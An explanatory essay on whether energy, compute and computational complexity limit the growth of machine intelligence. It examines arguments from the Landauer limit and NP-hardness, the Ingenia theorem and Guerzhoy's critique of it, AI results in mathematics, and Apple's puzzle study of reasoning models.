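# Physical limits, engineering bottlenecks and the pace of machine intelligence

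## The argument and the terms it uses

Developers have improved artificial intelligence (AI) systems partly by using far more computer chips and electricity. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Forecasters disagree about how long this growth can continue and how much it will improve AI systems.

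Some people think machine intelligence must stall, or at least slow greatly, because harder problems need so much more computing and energy. Others answer that no known law of physics prevents further progress and that the remaining obstacles are engineering problems. Much of the disagreement is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which might follow AGI and would be far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field.

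The first view has several recent defenders. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, complains that forecasters neglect "the physical reality of computation". Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computation keeps growing exponentially, AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades will be thermodynamics and the Earth's finite heat capacity, rather than data or capital.

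Pieced together from its various versions, the argument is a chain:

1. The problems worth solving are hard.
2. Harder problems take disproportionately more computation.
3. Computation costs energy.
4. Energy, chips and money are finite.
5. So the capability of machines stalls, or rises only slowly.

Most authors defend only part of it. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay on an investment firm's blog, stays near the top of the chain. It argues that no computing machine is likely to solve some problems efficiently, so hard problems will limit AI systems just as they limit people. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructs an eight-step version that leaves out energy, and then argues against it. The five-link chain also needs one of Gwern's steps, the assumption that solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater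 reward. Without it, a machine could gain a great deal in the world from being able to solve only slightly larger problems.

### Units and growth

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine completes each second, and FLOP/J is the number it completes for each joule of energy. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts today's chips at about 10¹³ FLOP/J, or ten trillion operations per joule. Dividing the number of operations in a job by this efficiency gives the energy the job needs. A job of 10²⁴ FLOP on such chips takes 10¹¹ joules, or about 28 megawatt-hours, excluding cooling. Chips ten times as efficient would need 2.8 megawatt-hours. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude,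 and people in this debate count in orders of magnitude because the quantities differ by so many of them.

"Disproportionately more" can describe very different rates of growth. Suppose three problems each have a size n, such as the number of stops on a delivery route, and the methods for solving them take n, n² and 2ⁿ steps. The number of steps grows linearly for the first, follows a power law for the second (the size raised to a fixed power), and grows exponentially for the third (it multiplies by a fixed factor each time the size goes up by one).

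| Size n | Linear: n | Power law: n² | Exponential: 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | about 1.1 trillion |

A thousand times more compute can handle a problem a thousand times larger if the computation required grows linearly with problem size, and one about 32 times larger if it grows as n². If it grows as 2ⁿ, the extra compute can handle only ten more stops. The argument from hard problems is strong in the last case and fairly weak in the first, so much depends on which kind of growth applies to the tasks people care about.

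It also depends on how fast the supply of compute grows. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly gains: 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from larger investment and 3 from more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. They warn that each factor is uncertain. If effective compute does grow tenfold a year, progress would continue even if the compute required rises exponentially with capability. In the example above, that growth would add about 3.3 stops to the route every year. Capability would grow linearly, which they count as slow. If capability instead rose in proportion to effective compute, it would grow exponentially too. They say nobody can settle the matter definitively.

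The shape of a curve also depends on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of chess. Elo ratings for chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, and people cite this as a case of slow, linear progress. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a player of fixed strength. A claim like "exponential compute buys only linear gains" therefore means little until someone says how the gains are measured.

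### A compact version

The LessWrong post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* states most of the argument in a few lines. LessWrong is a web forum for discussing rationality and AI, and one commenter there calls the post's author hippke. The technological singularity is a supposed runaway increase in machine intelligence. The usual mechanism for it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable, and those successors do that research even better.

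The author starts from the Landauer limit, the least heat released when one bit of information is erased at a given temperature. The author assumes that this limit holds and that reversible computing, which would avoid it by not erasing anything, is impractical. Each operation then requires a minimum amount of energy, from which the author derives a minimum price. The author also assumes that general intelligence scales sublinearly with compute, so that doubling the compute less than doubles the intelligence, and that algorithms will stop improving at some point. The author gives the assumption about the Landauer limit a prior probability of 90% and the assumption about sublinear scaling about 80%, with no separate figure for algorithms. If these two assumptions are independent, the probability that both hold is 72%.

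The author supports sublinear scaling with three observations: splitting a calculation across many processors is never perfectly efficient, running a chip at a higher frequency raises its power use quadratically, and copies of an agent can't divide most tasks evenly. These are true enough, but they concern how quickly a machine finishes a given task. They don't show how much more intelligent a machine becomes with more compute.

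The author illustrates the conclusion with an AGI that has an intelligence of 200 points and draws 1 kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater. A few more points may need ten times the power. This is a mock illustration, and nobody has measured such a relationship. Suppose each tenfold increase in power added five points. The machine would reach 205 points at 10 kilowatts, 215 at a megawatt and 230 at a gigawatt, the output of a large power station. Further gains would seem severely limited, but the example starts at 200 points, and in the comments the author puts the human range at 50 to 200. The illustration therefore grants that a machine drawing 1 kilowatt could match the most intelligent people who have ever lived, which is already most of what people who worry about such machines fear.

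The author concludes that the exponential rise in capabilities "would likely break down before a singularity is reached". As a commenter pointed out, the premises support the claim that growth breaks down at some point, but they don't establish where. If a singularity means growth to literal infinity, the Landauer limit isn't needed to rule it out, because the universe is finite. But the term could also mean a week of self-improvement that far surpasses human intelligence and tapers off after ten doublings (a factor of about a thousand), and the premises don't exclude that.

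The author answered that we don't know whether anything much more intelligent than a human can exist. Intelligence might go a thousand times higher or level off at 210. This is a much weaker claim than the title suggests. The premises about energy also add little to it, because a limit at 210 would come from the nature of intelligence, and cheap electricity wouldn't raise it.

### Ceiling, price and pace

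The last step of the argument, "stalls, or rises only slowly", combines three conclusions that need different evidence. A ceiling means that machines can't pass a certain level of capability. A high price means that they could pass it, but only at a cost few would pay. A slow pace means that they will pass it, but later than enthusiasts expect.

Ord lists several kinds of ceiling on an intelligence explosion. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and would fail to predict chaotic systems. But an intelligence explosion could also level off well below these limits. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same compute. These lower ceilings would limit anyone using those technologies, but a new kind of chip or algorithm would lift them.

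In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh thinks machine intelligence may well run into limits, but he sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or close to them. He also sees little reason to suppose that they lie far above us. Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, at least for large collectives of AI systems, since software can be copied and sped up in ways that brains can't. Against the argument from speed, Walsh points out that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This objection is weaker for a machine that can already do research, because a thousand such machines working at high speed would get through a lot of research even if none of them was cleverer than a person.

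In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute could grow by about 24 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth before it reaches a physical limit. Even if that number is off by a wide margin, the limit could still be far above today's level. They also say that progress could slow long before that limit because of diminishing returns or regulation, so we can infer little about pace from their estimate.

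Most of the LessWrong post is about price, which is a separate question. It states that training larger models may become "prohibitively expensive (or financially unattractive) for marginal gains". Whether it does depends on what the gains are worth. Using ten times the power to score a few points higher is a poor trade if a cheaper system does nearly the same work, but possibly a very good one if only the stronger system can do the work at all. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload will keep falling at least fourfold a year if trends in hardware and algorithms hold. A job that costs a billion dollars today would then cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years, so a prohibitive price would mostly delay the training of larger models.

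One can expect slow progress without believing that a ceiling is near. Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but still rejected the idea of runaway growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow explosively. He says explicitly that they don't make such growth physically impossible, but argues that its defenders haven't supplied the evidence that so strong a prediction needs.

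A common model of pace assumes that capability, A, grows at the rate kAʳ, where k is a constant and r describes how much present capability helps with the next improvement. Growth is linear when r = 0, exponential when r = 1 and hyperbolic when r is above 1. In the hyperbolic case, the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally to happen; something will stop the real process first. The simplest way to add a limit to the formula is to subtract a term, so that A grows at the rate kA − kA²/K. While A is small, the second term hardly matters and the curve looks exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth ends, which gives an S-shaped, or logistic, curve.

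The early part of a growth curve therefore doesn't show where the ceiling is. Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population and predicted an infinite number of people in 2026. Population did keep growing very fast for some time, but United Nations projections have since shown it levelling off at around 11 billion. Thorstad uses the example against people who extrapolate AI progress. It also weakens arguments that rely only on the existence of a limit, because a demographer in 1960 who knew that growth must flatten somewhere could not have inferred from this whether it would flatten at 4 billion or 40 billion.

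Growth can also have a ceiling without any outside limit. If a system starts at 100 and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5, with each gain half the last, it can improve itself forever and never reach 200. Walsh uses this arithmetic to show that endless self-improvement needn't produce dramatic results. He is right, though the halving is his assumption. Progress can also be fast even when there is a limit on its pace. Ord thinks it likely that each round of AI research has some minimum duration. If every round still improved the system by a fixed percentage, growth would eventually become exponential, and possibly very steep.

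### Four kinds of obstacle

How machines could get past an obstacle depends on what kind of obstacle it is. A physical limit is a bound that they could pass only if known physics were wrong. One example is the Landauer limit, which applies to computers that erase information. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on that scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware", so engineers can improve hardware a great deal before reaching this one.

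A mathematical theorem is just as firm, but it holds only under stated conditions, so the way past it is to find a case that doesn't meet them. Amdahl's law, which lies behind the LessWrong author's remark about splitting up calculations, is an example. Thorstad explains that if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole can never run more than ten times faster. Spending more money doesn't change this limit, but a different method without the slow tenth could exceed it without violating the theorem.

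An empirical trend is a regularity that people have measured but no physical law guarantees. A famous example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Trends can speed up or slow down, so they can support forecasts but can't show that something is impossible. An engineering bottleneck is a shortage or design problem that slows progress but that no known physical law makes permanent, such as too few power stations or chip factories. Money and time relieve bottlenecks, though it sometimes takes a lot of both.

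Real obstacles tend to combine physical limits with engineering bottlenecks. To explain why Moore's law is faltering, Thorstad points to circuits that overheat "given current technology", factories that cost billions of dollars, and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. The cost of factories is a bottleneck, but the size of atoms is a physical limit, at least on making transistors smaller.

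The LessWrong post has the same problem. Its 90% figure covers both the Landauer limit, which is physics, and the claim that reversible computing is impractical, which is an engineering forecast. Someone could be nearly certain of the limit but quite unsure of the forecast. Its 80% figure covers sublinear scaling, which has to rest on measured trends, although the post offers a theorem as one of the reasons for it. Algorithms plausibly must stop improving at some point, and this is provable for some problems, but the post doesn't estimate how far off that point is.

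## What complexity theory says about hard problems

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. It offers the strongest support for the first two links of the chain, that the problems worth solving are hard and that harder problems take disproportionately more computation. Some of its results are theorems, so their exact scope matters.

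Take a computer that performs a billion steps a second. A good sorting method, such as merge sort, puts a list of n names in order in about n log n steps. Comparing every name with every other name takes about n² steps. Trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ. The computer would need these times:

| Size n | n log n | n² | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.15 microseconds | 0.9 microseconds | 1 second |
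| 60 | 0.35 microseconds | 3.6 microseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 0.66 microseconds | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 seconds | 17 minutes | a number of years with over 300,000 digits |

Complexity theorists mainly distinguish polynomial growth, where the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size n, from faster growth. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of those where a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding that evidence takes longer.

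The travelling-salesman problem shows the difference between checking a solution and finding one. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities or, in the yes-or-no version, to decide whether there is a round trip shorter than, say, 5,000 kilometres. Anyone who has such a route can prove it by adding up the distances. Finding one is harder, since even twenty cities allow about 61 quadrillion round trips.

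A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for all of them. The travelling-salesman problem is NP-hard, and so is satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Nobody knows a fast method that always gives the exact answer to an NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it, and whether P equals NP remains the best-known open question in the field. A proof that P and NP differ would show that no polynomial number of steps is enough for NP-hard problems, but not that they need 2ⁿ steps.

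### The case from chemistry

In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, a blog post that Gwern quotes at length, the technologist and writer Ramez Naam argues from computational chemistry. Chemists began simulating molecules on computers in the 1950s. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing than it did then, but the simulations are still hard. The running time of the fastest methods grows as n², and Naam says these methods are also the most limited and least accurate. The computation needed to model a quantum system exactly grows exponentially.

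If the work doubles with every extra particle, a trillion times more compute is enough for only about 40 more particles. Naam thinks most interesting real-world problems are closer in difficulty to chemistry than to sorting. He suspects that designing a more intelligent machine is one of these harder problems, so he expects the progress of self-improving AI to slow down.

The chemistry is good evidence that compute alone doesn't produce exact answers, but as Naam himself says, chemists use approximations that need far less work. Naam also pointed out that some important cases of protein folding are exponentially difficult to compute. Approximation has gone further there since he wrote. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of many proteins accurately because it has learned from known structures and doesn't try to simulate the physics in full. The exact problem is still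 as intractable as it was, some of the system's predictions are badly wrong, and biologists still have to run experiments, but AlphaFold 2 is enormously useful.

### Gwern's reconstruction

Naam's posts leave several steps unstated. Gwern fills them in:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or in a similarly difficult class.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the tasks are small.
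3. So the best agent will solve only slightly larger ones than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, all AIs together have small consequences.
8. So AI as a whole will have only small long-term consequences.

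Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but considers each of the first five questionable or false.

The first premise is weak because proofs of hardness concern methods that must give the best possible answer for every input, including the worst. Most people need neither the best answer nor a method that works on every input. Quicksort, a sorting method, takes about n² steps to sort n items in its worst case, against n log n for merge sort, yet programmers often prefer it because it is usually faster. Solvers have also found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. The number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits, so the solvers ruled out huge groups of routes at once instead of trying each one.

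This is consistent with the travelling-salesman problem being NP-hard, because NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows across all possible maps, not how hard any particular map is. It does show that a problem can be NP-hard and still have large cases that people can solve. Large cases of satisfiability can often be solved too, and engineers routinely use SAT solvers in computer security and to check software. Gwern cites a planner by the computer scientist Rintanen that solved an airport-scheduling problem with 1.12 million variables and 108 million clauses, which would be hopeless if such formulas were typically as hard as the hardest ones.

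People can also settle for an answer that is nearly the best. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. On a journey of 10,000 kilometres, that would add less than five kilometres. Closing the last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount of computation, but the difference would hardly matter to a delivery company. For some NP-hard problems, though, even getting close to the best answer is NP-hard, so whether approximation works has to be settled for each problem separately.

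There are other ways around a hardness proof. A randomised method can occasionally give a wrong answer, but running it several times makes an error less likely than a hardware fault. A specialised method can exploit what its user knows about the input. For example, a program that sorts only whole numbers within a limited range can take fewer than n log n steps. Sometimes the easiest option is to change the problem. If a warehouse robot drives worse than a human worker, the owner can paint lines on the floor for it to follow.

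Gwern objects to the third premise because complexity classes are designed to leave out constant factors, such as chip speed and code quality. Two agents can face the same growth curve and still differ greatly in what they can do. Better code and specialised hardware can bring gains of several orders of magnitude. Naam's argument also assumes a fixed amount of compute, but an agent with money can buy more computers.

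How much a faster machine helps depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. Gwern is right about polynomial problems. For problems where every method takes exponential time, Naam's pessimism about faster machines seems justified, and an agent would need to accept a different kind of answer, such as an approximate one.

### Small advantages and large rewards

The fourth premise is about the world, and complexity theory has no bearing on it. A small advantage can decide an outcome, as when a horse wins a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few percent would gain a great deal by cutting its costs by one or two percent. Gwern gives a chess example using Elo ratings from 2016. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2,882, and the leading chess program, Komodo, was rated 3,358. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94%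 in a single game. If no games were drawn, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. The same mechanism undermines the fifth premise, because an agent that makes many decisions can accumulate small advantages.

Gwern also points to animal brains. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a human about 86 billion, or 113 times as many. A human seems unlikely to be 113 times as clever on any absolute scale, so each extra neuron probably added less intelligence than the one before. Yet humans, unlike cats, have remade the planet, so the extra neurons had vast effects on the world despite their diminishing returns in intelligence.

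These examples show that the fourth premise is sometimes false, but not that it usually is. Gwern's best cases are contests in which a slightly better competitor takes most of the prize, and plenty of useful work isn't like that. A delivery route that is 1% shorter saves 1% of the fuel. One would have to know how much of an AI's work is competitive before concluding that its small advantages will matter a lot. Gwern similarly concludes that anyone who argues that computational limits constrain AI has to connect those limits to performance on actual tasks, and then to economic or military results.

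As for the seventh premise, software can exist in large numbers even if it isn't especially clever. Becoming a Go champion takes a person many years, and only a few of the millions of children who learn the game succeed. Copying a program that plays at that level takes no further training. Billions of machines could change society even if they were no better than people at any NP-hard problem.

### Limits that apply to people too

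Gwern quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson on a further weakness. If P and NP differ, that limits all ordinary digital computers, and plausibly human brains as well, so we can't learn anything from it about the difference between the two. Robots could outdo humanity just by being smarter than us, with rules of thumb that are imperfect but better than the imperfect ones evolution gave us. They wouldn't need to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

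People plan journeys, schedule factories and prove theorems, all of which are NP-hard or worse in general. They do these things badly compared with an ideal solver, which leaves room for a system to do better. I think this is the most damaging objection to using complexity theory to argue for a ceiling near human level.

Machines play Go better than people even though the game is computationally hard, so this kind of difficulty does not by itself keep machines below human level. Gwern notes that Go has an enormous number of possible positions, and that even deciding who wins from a given position on a board of arbitrary size may be harder than anything in NP. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, has argued that mathematics contains problems so complicated that they will always challenge computers, so people who work on them need not fear for their jobs. But in the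 same passage he gives chess and Go as examples of what AI does at superhuman levels.

Assuming that P and NP differ, complexity theory rules out a fast method that gives the exact answer to every instance of an NP-hard problem, however intelligent the system looking for one. For example, beyond some problem size, an AI could not guarantee to find the provably best schedule for every airline in a reasonable time, whatever the routes and constraints.

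Cryptography is where this sort of limit matters most in practice, because the person who sets the problem wants it to be hard. An attacker can't hope for an easy instance the way a route planner can. If a cipher uses a 128-bit secret key and there is no shortcut to finding it, a machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about five trillion years on average. The security of real ciphers also rests on a conjecture, and a stronger one than P ≠ NP, because typical instances have to be hard, not just the worst ones. Some widely used systems depend on factoring large numbers being hard, but a large enough quantum computer would make it easy.

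Still, cryptography limits only what attackers can do by calculation, and they have other options. Gwern describes the methods of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden's leaks revealed. The agency intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them, stole private keys, and introduced weaknesses into commonly used software. The difficulty of the underlying mathematics was often among the least important factors in a system's security. An AI that could never break a good cipher might still read the messages by using methods like these.

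### A claimed proof that AI can't learn to be human-like

The argument so far has concerned the tasks an AI faces once it exists. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) apply complexity theory to building one. They claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". Their result, the Ingenia theorem, is named after Dr Ingenia, an imaginary AI builder who works under highly idealised conditions. They reason that if the task is intractable even for Dr Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for real companies.

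The theorem concerns a problem that they call AI-by-Learning. Dr Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D, that is, a source that produces pairs of situations and behaviours with certain probabilities. Each pair consists of a situation s and something a person did in it. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of behaviours that people might display in situation s. The task is to find a program A, no longer than a given length K, whose behaviour is human-like more often than chance would make it:

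Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

The left side is the probability that the program behaves as a person might. The fraction on the right is the probability of achieving this by picking a behaviour at random, and ε is a small margin. Dr Ingenia needn't succeed every time, as long as the probability of success isn't negligible. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of their size n.

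This is a very low bar, so a proof that nobody can clear it would be remarkable. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and a program that succeeded 1.01% of the time could qualify.

The proof is a reduction. It shows that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already know to be intractable. The input to Perfect-vs-Chance consists of strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1. The task is to decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either some short, efficient program predicts the label perfectly, or no short program beats a coin toss by more than a tiny margin.

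The reduction works as follows:

1. Assume that a fast learning machine for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the strings as if they were situations, and the labels as if they were human behaviours.
3. Take the program that it produces and test it on fresh examples.
4. If a perfect short program exists, the machine has a fair chance of producing one that does noticeably better than a coin toss. If none exists, whatever it produces will do no better than chance.
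5. Repeat this a few times, and the test scores reveal which of the two cases holds.

Since that would solve an intractable problem quickly, the fast learning machine can't exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw in the second step. The learning machine was supposed to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to strings and labels from any source that a fast program can sample. A machine could be excellent at learning from people and useless on those strings. The argument needs D to be the same distribution throughout, but D stands for the distribution of human behaviour in the informal part of the original paper and for an arbitrary distribution in the appendix.

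Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Photographs have a regular structure, and a chess player's moves have to obey the rules of chess. A fast program can generate data that no machine can feasibly learn, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. Van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that anything like this arises naturally in what people do. Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work if AI-by-Learning really means learning from any source. But then it shows only that some simple functions are impossible to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

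He also shows that the same argument would rule out learning tasks that are known to be learnable. One example is recognising the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image-recognition systems. Every mathematical step stays the same if this task replaces "human-like AI", so learning it ought to be intractable too, but a neural network did it in 2012. The proof would work equally well for the trivial task of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

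Guerzhoy describes two obstacles to repairing the proof, though he doesn't claim that repair is impossible. First, a proof about human-like behaviour needs a mathematical definition of "human-like", and there isn't one. Second, it has to account for a learner's built-in biases, the assumptions that make some patterns easier for it to find than others. No learning method is best for every conceivable problem, but a convolutional neural network learns images easily because its design suits the structure of natural images. Researchers may never find a design that suits human cognition equally well, but no theorem currently shows that they will fail.

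Another possible repair is to find some part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a hash function. People can follow algorithms, including cryptographic ones. Guerzhoy replies that human working memory is small and people generally use pen and paper to carry out such algorithms. Learning gets easier if the training data includes their intermediate steps, and removing those steps makes the problem artificial. An AI's inability to predict messages encrypted with a secret key it has never seen would be unremarkable.

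Van Rooij and her co-authors give some weight to the proof's restriction to distributions that a fast program can sample, which excludes some exotic sources of data. Guerzhoy answers that it still allows a great many distributions that have nothing to do with people, and I don't see how the restriction closes the gap. Neerlandistiek, an online journal of Dutch studies, put the result more cautiously in a 2024 summary of one of van Rooij's talks: learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That condition makes the claim much more defensible, but AI developers make additional assumptions whenever they choose a network design.

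According to the same summary, the theorem was part of van Rooij's wider case against what she and her colleagues call "Makeism", the project of building models that mimic human intelligence. She wants researchers to use computational models to form theories about the mind. That may be good advice for cognitive science whether or not the theorem holds. But the theorem doesn't settle whether AI faces a computational obstacle, and Guerzhoy acknowledges that he hasn't proved that learning from human data is tractable.

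### Finding mathematical proofs

Mathematics is a better place to look for a limit, because the problem has an exact definition and some of the hardness results don't depend on any conjecture. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) argue that open mathematical questions will remain hard for computers to settle for essentially the same reason they are hard for people.

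Finding proofs can be framed as a yes-or-no problem of whether a given mathematical statement follows from the accepted axioms. It follows from the work of Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s that, for axioms strong enough for ordinary mathematics, no algorithm can answer this correctly for every statement. No future machine of the kind we know how to build will change that. A computer can list all possible proofs and will eventually find one if it exists, but if none exists, the search may go on for ever.

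Deciding whether a statement is true can still be very hard when the mathematics is restricted. Presburger arithmetic, which has whole numbers and addition but no multiplication, does have an algorithm for this. But in 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin published a proof that any such algorithm must take more than 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ steps for some statements of length n, where c is a fixed constant. If c were 0.1, a statement of 50 symbols could need about four billion steps, and one of 100 symbols about 10³⁰⁸. Even in propositional logic, which has only connectives such as "and", "or" and "not", deciding whether a formula is a theorem is as hard as showing that a SAT formula has no solution.

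Dean and Naibo conclude from these results that AI won't substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs. The weak point is again that the statements people care about may differ from statements in general. Dean and Naibo recognize this and give an example from prime numbers, where a special test for numbers of the form 2ᵐ − 1 is much faster than the methods for numbers in general. The questions mathematicians choose to study might likewise be easier than arbitrary statements of the same length, or they might be harder. Rabin raised this question in 1974, and Dean and Naibo know of no systematic attempt to answer it.

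Computers have already produced new results on hard mathematical problems. In 2016 researchers used a SAT solver to settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c²) is all one colour. This can be done for the numbers 1 to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included. The solver's proof took up more than 200 terabytes. In 2023 FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes short programs and an automatic scorer keeps the best ones, found a set of 512 points, no three of them in a line, in an eight-dimensional grid with three positions along each side. The previous record was 496.

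Dean and Naibo say that such results have two things in common. The computer found them by brute force, generating and testing candidates, and the statements have the form "there is an object with such-and-such a property", where a computer can check the property. One example is then enough to prove the statement. Most of the famous open questions don't have this form. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Checking examples could refute it but never prove it, because there are infinitely many even numbers.

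Dean and Naibo describe the case studies carefully, but they use "brute force" broadly. FunSearch went through about 2.5 million rounds, while the number of possible sets of points has more than 1,900 digits, so something was guiding the search extremely well. They admit that this needs an explanation and that they don't have one. They also concede that the logical form of a conjecture is less of a barrier than it looks, since "there is a proof of Goldbach's conjecture" is itself a claim that a computer-checkable object exists. A machine can search for that proof without examining any even numbers.

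When they wrote, they knew of no high-profile open question that a computer could reasonably be credited with resolving, and they thought one might be a long way off. AI systems have since become far better at mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best score was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that no AI had solved. These problems have known answers, though, so the score is only indirect evidence of whether AI can resolve open questions.

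In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The manuscripts reportedly include a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one family of geometric objects and a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). OpenAI says that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so it is too early to treat all 722 as established.

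Dean and Naibo list the full Hodge conjecture as a substantial open question, and this result is only a special case of it. The result on the zeta function may be harder to reconcile with their view. Proving that a function has no zeros in a region means ruling out infinitely many points, which no search for a single example could do. If the proof is correct, AI's successes already extend beyond the simple kind of statement that Dean and Naibo expected. This would not contradict the theorems of Gödel, Church and Turing, because a machine can settle many of the questions mathematicians ask without having a method that settles them all.

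## How AI performance changes as tasks get harder

Complexity theory describes how difficulty grows in general, but nobody can use it to predict where a particular AI system will start to fail. Researchers can find that point by making one kind of task larger until the system fails.

The best-known test of how AI performance changes as tasks get harder came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out many intermediate steps before answering. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers must swap places along a line, which takes (n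 + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

The researchers ran each model 25 times at each size, and a simulator checked every move. Models could write up to 64,000 tokens, which are words or word fragments.

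The reasoning models became less accurate as the puzzles grew, and then their accuracy dropped to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks, which require 127 and 255 moves. In River Crossing, it mostly happened at three pairs, which require only 11 moves. Versions of the same models without long reasoning did about as well or better on the smallest puzzles and worse on medium ones, and both kinds failed on the large ones.

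The models at first spent more reasoning tokens as the puzzles got larger. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they spent fewer, even though most runs were well below the length limit. The drop was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Putting the solution method in the prompt hardly helped, and the models still failed at about the same size.

The collapse doesn't follow the puzzles' computational difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers suspect that the models saw few of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training because they are rare on the web.

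### Objections and reruns

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) correctly pointed out that a three-person boat can't carry six or more pairs across under these rules, so Apple had marked models as failing at puzzles that have no solution. The revised paper leaves those cases out. But most models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable, so their performance still collapses after the correction.

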